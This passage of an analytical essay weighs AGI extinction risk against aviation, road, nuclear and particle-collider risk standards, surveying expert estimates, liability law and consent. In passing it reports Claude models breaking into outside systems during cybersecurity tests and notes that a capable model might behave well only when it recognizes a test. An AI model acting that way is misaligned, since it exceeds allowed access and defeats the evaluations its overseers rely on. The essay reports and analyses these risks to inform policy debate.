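To apply the standard, a manufacturer lists what the aircraft's systems do and works out what would happen if each function failed. Its engineers then estimate the chance of each catastrophic condition on an average flight, using the same kind of fault-by-fault calculation as nuclear engineers, and divide by the flight's length in hours. A condition with a 5 in a billion chance of occurring on a five-hour flight would just pass. The engineers must also show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that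 failure is.

Sassofia (2024), a training company, describes "extremely improbable" conditions as ones that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, we would expect nine accidents.

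Commercial jets have done better than the overall objective requires. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. The objective would allow about eight accidents from system failures in that many hours. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025, excluding the Air India crash because its cause was still undetermined.

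The standard doesn't cover everything that can bring an aircraft down. Structural strength comes under separate rules, and investigators found fatigue cracks in the mount of the engine that fell off at Louisville. The American aviation regulator's guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also exempts some evacuation equipment, because evacuations can happen in too many ways to calculate the probabilities. The regulator instead requires particular design features or reliability tests.

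Even when engineers can calculate a probability, it may rest on a bad assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. As Congress required in a 2020 law, FAA guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them.

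The one-in-a-billion figure protects people on the ground mainly by preventing crashes, and it doesn't limit the risk to any particular householder. Airlines that want to keep their passengers alive therefore also protect the people below, but this overlap is weaker for cargo flights, which carry only a few crew. Boeing counts 16 deaths on board cargo jets and 48 outside them in the decade to 2025, though some of the 48 may have been in other aircraft.

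### Why people may fly over strangers

This one-way risk is acceptable mainly because it is small. If aircraft killed Americans on the ground as often as cars kill pedestrians, about 18 people a day, it is hard to believe that the public would let airlines keep flying, even though they would bring the same wide benefits and could still pay damages.

A risk's small size is not quite enough by itself to make it acceptable. A man who fired a rifle into the air over a large town for fun might impose only a minute risk on each resident, but they could still reasonably object because they would get nothing from it. The Delaware Code permits ordinary flights but makes it a crime to perform stunts over a thickly inhabited area. Stunts are more dangerous than ordinary flights, but they also benefit the people below much less.

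People who never fly still receive post, medicines and visitors by air, and an air ambulance may one day carry them to hospital. The researchers who first calculated the risk to Americans on the ground described its victims as getting no benefit from the activity. That may be true of the flight that hits a house, but not of aviation as a whole. Even these modest benefits are a fair return for a risk of 1 in 68 million.

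Compensation seems to matter less, since Americans accept overflight as readily in states that make victims prove negligence as in Delaware, which does not. It is still reasonable to offer it to the few who are harmed, and it is possible because even a terrible crash leaves nearly everybody else alive. The deadliest accident for people on the ground, in a market in Kinshasa in 1996, killed more than 200.

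Regulation matters because a householder cannot inspect the aircraft overhead. It gives her reason to believe the risk is small, and it lets officials ground a model that turns out to be unsafe, as they did with the type that crashed at Louisville.

Defenders of AGI can therefore fairly say that a risk may be acceptable even if it is one-way and nobody can escape it. But to use the aircraft precedent, they would need good evidence that the risk to each person is extremely small. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to adapt risk-management methods from aviation and nuclear power to AI, but find that such work is still limited.

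Early aircraft were far more dangerous, as a defender might reply, and nobody made their builders meet a one-in-a-billion standard. But those aircraft were few and small, and they mostly endangered the people in them. The law was also stricter about damage on the ground while flying was dangerous. In 1938 the American Law Institute still thought that even a well-built aeroplane could not be completely controlled, and most states relaxed their liability rules only as flying became safer.

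### "Would you board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing?"

Critics of AGI also use an aviation analogy. In a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding an aircraft when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. They based the figure on a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts.

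AI Impacts had contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. It put its questions about extinction to smaller groups:

- 149 people gave the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%.
- 162 people gave the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%.

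The "half" in the essay matches the second group. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The mismatch may exist because different people answered the two questions, but it still suggests that the answers were rough and sensitive to wording. All 738 respondents could also answer a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and 48% of those who did gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

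A larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, gave similar results. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, and the medians were again 5% or 10%, but about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found the least worried tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The essay's claim about "half" fairly summarized some of the answers, but many researchers gave much lower figures.

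The image conveys the size of a 10% risk well. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports eight fatal accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one in 4.8 million. If one flight in ten crashed, there would be more than 10,000 crashes a day.

The aircraft analogy is less apt in other ways. An aircraft engineer can base an estimate on test results and millions of earlier flights, whereas the researchers were judging systems that nobody had built. The analogy also leaves out why the passenger is flying. A passenger who could take another flight tomorrow would be foolish to board, but someone with a fatal illness might accept a 10% risk if this were the only flight to a place with a cure. Those who expect AGI to cure diseases think many people are in that position.

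The most misleading word in the plane question is "board". BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, bases the question on an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and answers that he would get off. A passenger who gets off is safe, but a person who refuses to build or use AGI is still exposed to whatever other people build. Most people at risk from AGI are like people on the ground, except that this crash could kill all of them. In 2025, airliner accidents killed about 13 people on board for every one on the ground, whereas an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, few of them developers. Developers who would gladly accept the risk have answered only for themselves, and they would still have to justify imposing it on everyone else.

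## How large the risk from AGI is for one person

It is acceptable to fly over strangers mainly because the danger to each of them is tiny. A defender of AGI who cites flying or driving as a precedent therefore needs some idea of how likely an AGI catastrophe is. Many people have published estimates, though they can't count past catastrophes as officials count road deaths. Simple arithmetic converts any of these estimates into a yearly risk for one person.

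### The range of estimates

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that no other human activity was as dangerous as the work he was leaving. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, backed him in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

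Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance at about 50% without giving a time limit. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. The highest figure in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

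Commentators who think the danger is negligible rarely give a number. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told his followers that catastrophe was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Franzen thinks any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value its survival, and that people could use other AIs to fight back. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat.

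Surveys and forecasting exercises mostly give results between these extremes. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and forecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median of any group, at 4.75%. The median among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that answers to one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

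Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, deny that forecasters have any special evidence. But anyone who compares AGI with driving also relies on an estimate, even if they don't state it, and the arithmetic shows what it must be.

### Turning an estimate into a yearly risk

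A 10% chance of dying from AGI over ten years averages about 1% a year (1.05% if the yearly chance is constant). A 1% yearly risk is about 93 times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, 100 times the most that British regulators would normally tolerate for a member of the public, and 10,000 times the level they call broadly acceptable. An American would take more than 900 years to accumulate a 10% chance of dying in traffic. A typical American aged 30 has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of dying within a year from any cause, and adding one percentage point would make that about eight times as large.

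The table applies the same method to the estimates with a time limit. The third row uses the version of the survey question about the next 100 years, for which AI Impacts' *FAQ* also implies 5%.

| Estimate | As given | Average yearly chance | Multiple of US road risk | Multiple of the British limit | Multiple of the "broadly acceptable" level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% in ten years | Above 1 in 100 | Above 93 | Above 100 | Above 10,000 |
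| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | 4.75% by 2100 | 1 in 1,600 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 610 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% in 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 4.7 | 5 | 500 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 21,000 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 49 |

By the superforecasters' median estimate, AGI poses less than half the risk to an American that traffic does, which is the best support in these figures for the comparison with cars. That risk is still about five times the British benchmark for people living near a new nuclear station.

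AGI would be as dangerous to an American as the roads if the chance of it killing everyone over the next ten years were about 0.1%. The risk would reach the broadly acceptable level if that chance were 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Anyone who says that AGI is about as risky as driving therefore disagrees with Hubinger by a factor of nearly a hundred. LeCun's remark does not settle the question. If the yearly chance of a nuclear holocaust were 1 in 1,000, something ten times less likely would be right at the British limit.

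A yearly average can mislead if the risk varies from year to year. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risk low and that his 10% estimate applies to future systems without proper safeguards. The risk might then be close to zero this year and several percent in the year when somebody first runs a dangerous system.

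Not all estimates of "doom" measure the chance of death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction, the permanent loss of civilization and the permanent loss of human control over the future, any of which could happen without the others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. He added that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

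Multiplying a figure like Amodei's by the share of people who would die gives one person's risk of death. If such catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, his range of 10% to 25% would become 5% to 12.5%. Many people would also mind living under permanent machine control, but limits on fatal risk don't cover that.

Benthall (2026) raises another difficulty in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. If AI helped somebody make a lethal virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and somebody might have made it a little later without AI. AI is therefore responsible only for the risk it adds. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic were 0.1% without advanced AI and 0.3% with it, AI would add 0.2 percentage points. This correction matters for estimates that include misuse, but it barely changes an estimate of the chance that an AI system pursues goals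 of its own, because that danger wouldn't exist without the system.

### Why equal individual risk would not make the cases alike

If the ten-year chance of extinction from AGI were 0.1%, an American who cared only about surviving the coming year would have no reason to fear AGI more than traffic, because the individual risks would be about the same. But American roads kill about 100 people a day in separate crashes, whereas AGI would either kill all eight billion people this decade or, more probably, kill nobody.

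People made cars safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction or receive compensation for it. Extinction would also destroy what somebody who dies on the road usually leaves behind, such as their family, their town and whatever they worked for.

Errors in an estimate of extinction risk are also far harder to discover than errors in an estimate of road deaths. If American roads were a hundred times deadlier than officials believed, about 10,000 people would die every day, and the error would be obvious within a week. A decade without an AI catastrophe is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the ten-year risk of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Humanity would probably survive the decade in either case, with a chance of 90% or 99.9%, so after ten safe years this person should lower their belief in the 10% figure only from 50% to about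 47%. Smaller AI accidents could provide better evidence.

### The F-N lines at eight billion deaths

Industrial regulators already treat one large accident differently from many small ones, by setting limits on societal risk. The British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people, extended in proportion, follows the formula F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency and N the number of deaths. The old Dutch line was F = 0.001/N². For eight billion deaths:

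- the British line gives 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹), or about 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, which is once in 800 billion years;
- the Dutch line gives 0.001 ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁹), or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

Hubinger's estimate of 1% a year is eight billion times the British figure. Even a risk equal to that of American roads would be more than 80 million times too high by the British standard.

These results extend the limit lines far beyond the range they were drawn for, so they are less decisive against AGI than they look. British regulators, who had 50 deaths in mind, warned that their figure might not suit even a dam burst. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many. The natural risk from asteroids also exceeds the extended limit. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so a yearly limit of 10⁻¹² would forbid people to add even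 a thousandth of that risk.

The limit also applies to a single site with fairly local benefits, and a defender could reasonably say that a technology for the whole world should have the allowance of many sites. On the extended line, a site whose accidents always kill the same number of people may cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that number is, so a million such sites could cause 10,000. If AGI had that whole allowance, the permitted chance of killing everyone would be 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 800,000 a year. This limit is a million times looser than the original, but Hubinger's figure is still 8,000 times as high, and the risk of dying on American roads is 86 times as high.

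There are also reasons to be stricter. The lines are based on the assumptions that help will come from outside, the injured will recover and officials can tighten the rules afterwards, and all of these fail if an accident leaves no survivors. The exact figures for eight billion deaths therefore deserve little weight, but anyone who wants to apply industrial standards to AGI would need to explain why the permitted frequency should stop falling as the death toll rises.

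### Häggström's expected deaths

Häggström wrote his example of the taxi and the rising bridge, with its 1% chance of death, in August 2025 to question whether OpenAI's Sam Altman should release GPT-5. He admits that the cases differ. The passengers know their odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The model could also do far more good than a shorter taxi ride, and far more harm. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

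Häggström dismisses the benefits too quickly, since a larger gain can justify a larger risk. The true risk is also uncertain and could be much lower than 1%. His argument is stronger when he puts the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do with a nuclear reactor. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 without disaster is only weak evidence that the risk was below 1%, because a release with a 1% chance of disaster would still turn out well 99 times in 100.

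Häggström then asks what probability would be low enough. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 8,000, which he considers a great many for one technical product. He doesn't treat this as proof that the release would be wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and decision theorists disagree about whether such calculations should guide decisions.

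Counting future people makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ humans could still live on Earth, which raises the 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion. Some of his larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, would give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so a person who acted on such calculations could hardly leave the house. He now considers future generations an impractical detour in this debate, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

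The worry about Pascal applies only to very small probabilities. At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and refusing a risk that large takes no unusual reasoning. The result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis also depends on the probability. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, as in the example of the nuclear station's valve, then a one in a million chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths, costs £16 billion, and a sufficiently useful product might be worth that. At a 1% chance, the cost is £160 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year.

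### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT Exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the largest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that other things threaten to wipe out humanity even if it never builds advanced AI, and AI might save it from them.

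The logic holds, since taking a 2% risk makes humanity safer if it removes a larger one. Whether AGI would do so depends on how large the other risks are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks of existential catastrophe over the next century. Those from sources other than AI, mostly engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, add up to about 9%. AGI would have to remove more than a fifth of that to offset a 2% risk, which isn't absurd for a technology that might produce vaccines very quickly. But Ord's numbers are judgements too, and AI might increase some of these risks, as in Benthall's example of the virus.

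Aaronson's reason also supports building AGI eventually more than it supports building it now. If the other dangers add up to 9% a century, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to about 0.9 percentage points of additional risk from them. Waiting would be safer if ten more years of research cut the risk from AGI by more than that. This calculation leaves out the people who would die during the delay from diseases that AGI might have cured, and some supporters of fast development care most about them.

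Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he thinks is a double-digit percentage. The term is useful because it separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Aaronson and Häggström might disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or about how likely it would have to be before they would call a halt.

A Faust parameter is a matter of personal judgement, but 2% is very high by the standards of other industries. If all of that risk fell within ten years, each person's yearly risk would average 1 in 500, which is 20 times the British limit for the public and twice the limit for workers.

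### Risk that accumulates over releases

Häggström warns against using a figure like 2% to judge each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and Anthropic and Google may take it with each of their own models. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe is then 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. For the total risk over 35 releases to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

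The independence assumption probably exaggerates the danger. If one model is safe, a slightly improved version is more likely to be safe too, and most releases may add almost no risk. The warning still applies to any company that considers only the next model, but not to Aaronson, because his 2% covered the whole course of AI development.

Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers now measure marginal risk, the difference between a new model's risk and a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators use a similar rule, that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But existing transport systems have long safety records, whereas the AI baseline rises with every release, so the total risk could grow steadily while each model looked only slightly worse than the last.

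### The Trinity test

The physicists planning the atomic bomb faced a decision like the one AI companies face now. In 1942 one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy fast enough to heat the surrounding air, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction would not spread, because hot air would radiate its energy away faster than fusion could replace it.

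Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the fuller analysis in a report. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They nonetheless ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico, but the scientists had reached its main conclusion before the test.

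Accounts differ on whether anyone set a limit. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had told her they would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, close to Häggström's 8,000. Bethe later said that nobody had calculated any such probability, because the reaction was impossible.

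A small group of scientists and officials made the decision in secret. Even the people who lived near the test site knew nothing about it. Those in charge had the excuse of a world war and, until late in the project, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

Häggström thinks the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 resembles the 1946 report. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, and said that more research was needed. The model had already been released. The reports are similar, but the physicists had much better evidence. They could compare the rates at which energy was gained and lost, using physics they had tested in other ways. OpenAI had no comparable theory and could only report what testers had failed to make the model do.

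### Particle colliders and Kent's bound

In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the ordinary matter it touched, and eventually the Earth, into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and three others at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published their own analysis.

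Both groups had theoretical reasons for thinking there was no danger. They also used a natural experiment, since cosmic rays with similar energies have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years and the Moon has survived. From evidence of this kind, the CERN group calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. That figure was the largest risk the observations could not rule out, and the group believed the real risk was far smaller.

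The physicist Adrian Kent objected that such a bound was not reassuring by itself. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied it by a world population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound from Brookhaven's reviewers allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory could defend an experiment by saying that it would kill at most 120 bystanders on average. Kent argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe had to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even ignoring future generations, and that there was a respectable case for a much lower limit.

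Kent's bound is over a thousand times stricter than the extended British line, and Hubinger's estimate is ten trillion times higher than Kent's bound. The bound faces an objection that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made in 2010: no argument is reliable enough to establish such a small number. Suppose a paper puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but its reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Requiring 10⁻¹⁵ may therefore amount to banning anything that anyone can plausibly connect with the end of the world.

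The laboratories chose their own reviewers, all physicists, and then went ahead. CERN did much the same in 2008 for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, and courts in the United States and Europe rejected lawsuits to stop it. Critics could fairly complain that particle physicists had judged the risk of experiments that would benefit their own field.

Still, the colliders do little to support the case for building AGI. Their builders went ahead because nearly every expert thought the danger was zero and because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Machines more capable than people have no such natural precedent, and some of the people building AGI put the danger above 10%.

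### Whether AI developers state a tolerable probability

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve AI companies' safety documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity or described how it had decided what to tolerate, and almost none mentioned asking outsiders.

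Some AI companies defined how severe a harm had to be. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. xAI, Elon Musk's company, set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not set a tolerance level for losing control of its systems. Google DeepMind explained that its thresholds for misaligned AI were exploratory, so it gave them no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

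Most companies instead rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met if AI speeds up AI research so much that a full generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company can at least measure this. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability shows that a harm is possible, not how likely it is, which makes it hard to judge whether the precautions are sufficient.

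Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. A nuclear operator could not exceed its limit on the grounds that a neighbouring station had exceeded its own.

The companies can answer that they have no reliable way to calculate the probability, so a stated limit would seem more precise than it is. Häggström's criticism of their safety tests partly supports this answer. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, a capable model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, and the staff who run the tests are already exposed to the model. If the tests can't show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is hard to enforce.

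But a company doesn't need a forecast to say how much risk it would be wrong to take. Aaronson stated such a limit in one sentence, and British regulators set limits for reactors whose risks they could estimate only roughly. Under the extended British line, an industrial accident that kills 1,000 people or more may have a frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at about the same number of deaths but doesn't include a frequency.

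## Who creates the risk from AGI, who can avoid it and who benefits

In October 2026 the speaker of the New York City Council asked representatives of four AI companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the figure but said that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable, according to Izaguirre's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That puts the limit below 1%, though Dwyer didn't say how far below. If the risk from AGI were as small as the risk a passing airliner poses to people on the ground, hardly anyone would care who created it or who gained from it. Most published estimates are far higher, so anyone who defends the risk as tolerable also has to draw on arguments that people impose it on each other, can avoid it and share the benefits.

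### Developers, users and bystanders

Developers are the few companies that train the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. Users are the more than one billion people who use AI. Bystanders are everyone else, about seven billion people.

Developers endanger one another much as two aircraft in the same airspace do. If OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone this year, they would impose equal risks on each other's staff. Under Fletcher's test, neither would owe the other anything unless it was unusually careless. Each also has a reason to want the other to slow down, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Bystanders, however, face danger from both companies without endangering either.

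A defender of the driving analogy can reply that users also help create the risk, because their fees and data help companies build the next model. Each user contributes very little, but one car also adds very little to the danger on the roads. If a billion people each add a little to a danger they all face, users resemble drivers, and a user who complains about AGI is contributing to the problem, as a motorist who complains about traffic is.

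Even if this is right, it leaves out the seven billion people who don't use AI. They are the great majority of those at risk from AGI, whereas non-drivers are a minority in the United States.

The reply also exaggerates what users do. A driver who stays at home completely removes the danger from her car. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription takes a small monthly fee from a company that can raise money elsewhere, and the company still decides whether to train the next model. Using a chatbot runs a model that already exists, while training a frontier model creates a system whose abilities nobody knows until they test it, and even the tests can do harm. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, in which customers played no part, where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.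 Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Users create part of the risk. Someone who asks a model to help design a lethal virus endangers everybody, but very few users do anything like that. Fletcher would treat such a person like a reckless driver.

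### Training as an abnormally dangerous activity

The difference between using a chatbot and training a frontier model also matters in tort law. Tort law exempts drivers from strict liability because driving is common, but it doesn't exempt people who blast with explosives. Using a chatbot is now as common as driving, but only a few organizations train frontier models.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of some advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm their systems did. His argument depends on the claim that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. If that is true, a large risk remains even when the developer is careful, as it does when a careful crew blasts with explosives.

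There are two good answers to this. The first is that explosives have a long record of killing bystanders, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions, so a court may hesitate to call the activity highly dangerous. The second is that common usage also covers electricity lines and gas mains, and a popular chatbot is similarly a service that one company provides to many people. Training is different, because the company does it before anyone can use the result. Blasters are liable without proof of fault even though many people live in buildings whose foundations needed explosives, so a defender of AI companies can't exempt training just by pointing out that nobody gets a chatbot unless somebody trains it.

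Ordinary damages can't cover extinction, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that does £50 million of damage. At £2 million for each life, the expected cost of extinction is £16 billion. To make the developer face that cost, the court would have to add £160 billion to the £50 million whenever the smaller accident happened. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the court would have to add £1,600 trillion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount would add no deterrence. Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers' safety measures, but no insurer could pay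 sums like these either.

Legislators have begun to consider such ideas. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people not using their models, which is close to Fletcher's distinction. U.S. Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care normally requires only reasonable precautions, so bystanders would still bear the losses a careful company caused. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks strict liability may also be possible after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms.

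After those elections, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Strict liability could make AI development fairer to the victims of smaller accidents, as it did for owners of mines below a reservoir, but it would not make the risk mutual.

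### No place out of range

People can avoid many harms from AI. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it, and a parent can keep a child from using one. Some lesser catastrophes would also do less harm in certain places. A remote island might escape a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus, and a farmer with a well and a wood stove would suffer less than a city-dweller if a cyberattack cut off the power. Few people could afford to move somewhere safer, but many families beside chemical plants can't afford to move either.

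A family can reduce its risk from traffic, factories or aircraft by moving, but not its risk from human extinction, which by definition leaves no survivors anywhere.

Refusing to use AI doesn't protect a person from the risk of AGI. It might even leave her more exposed to some lesser dangers, for instance if other people were using AI to protect their computers from attack and she was not. The risk that aircraft pose to people on the ground is a good precedent for accepting an inescapable risk, but only if the risk is tiny.

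### Whether use amounts to consent

If people cannot avoid the risk from AGI, their consent to it could partly make up for that. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a defender of AGI development might say that people who choose a product so eagerly have agreed to what its maker is doing.

But consent normally requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and many users know little about what the companies hope to build or how dangerous some of their employees think it is. Others use AI because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. Liking one product also doesn't commit anyone to accepting a different one, so someone who uses AI to translate a letter hasn't said whether a company may build a machine that surpasses her at nearly everything.

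Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI wanted to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls this plan and criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing their systems without anybody's permission. Its claim that they never asked for people's opinions is slightly too harsh, because in 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of collecting public views. But participants were asked how a model should behave, not whether anyone should build AGI.

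Häggström considers whether the medical rule of informed consent could apply to Altman's decisions, which would mean asking every individual, and concludes that it doesn't suit large engineering projects. Individual vetoes would lead to the stalemates Hansson described and halt the technical progress that has made societies rich. Without a veto, people could not opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to call the procedure informed consent. The closest precedent Häggström finds is the debate over geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone on Earth.

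This helps the defence, because an AI company can't be at fault merely for not getting consent from each of eight billion people. Häggström still thinks the companies need collective consent through democratic politics. One reason he gives, which doesn't depend on extinction, is that even a successful AGI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He says this consent would be real only if AI risk were at the centre of election campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither when he wrote in August 2025.

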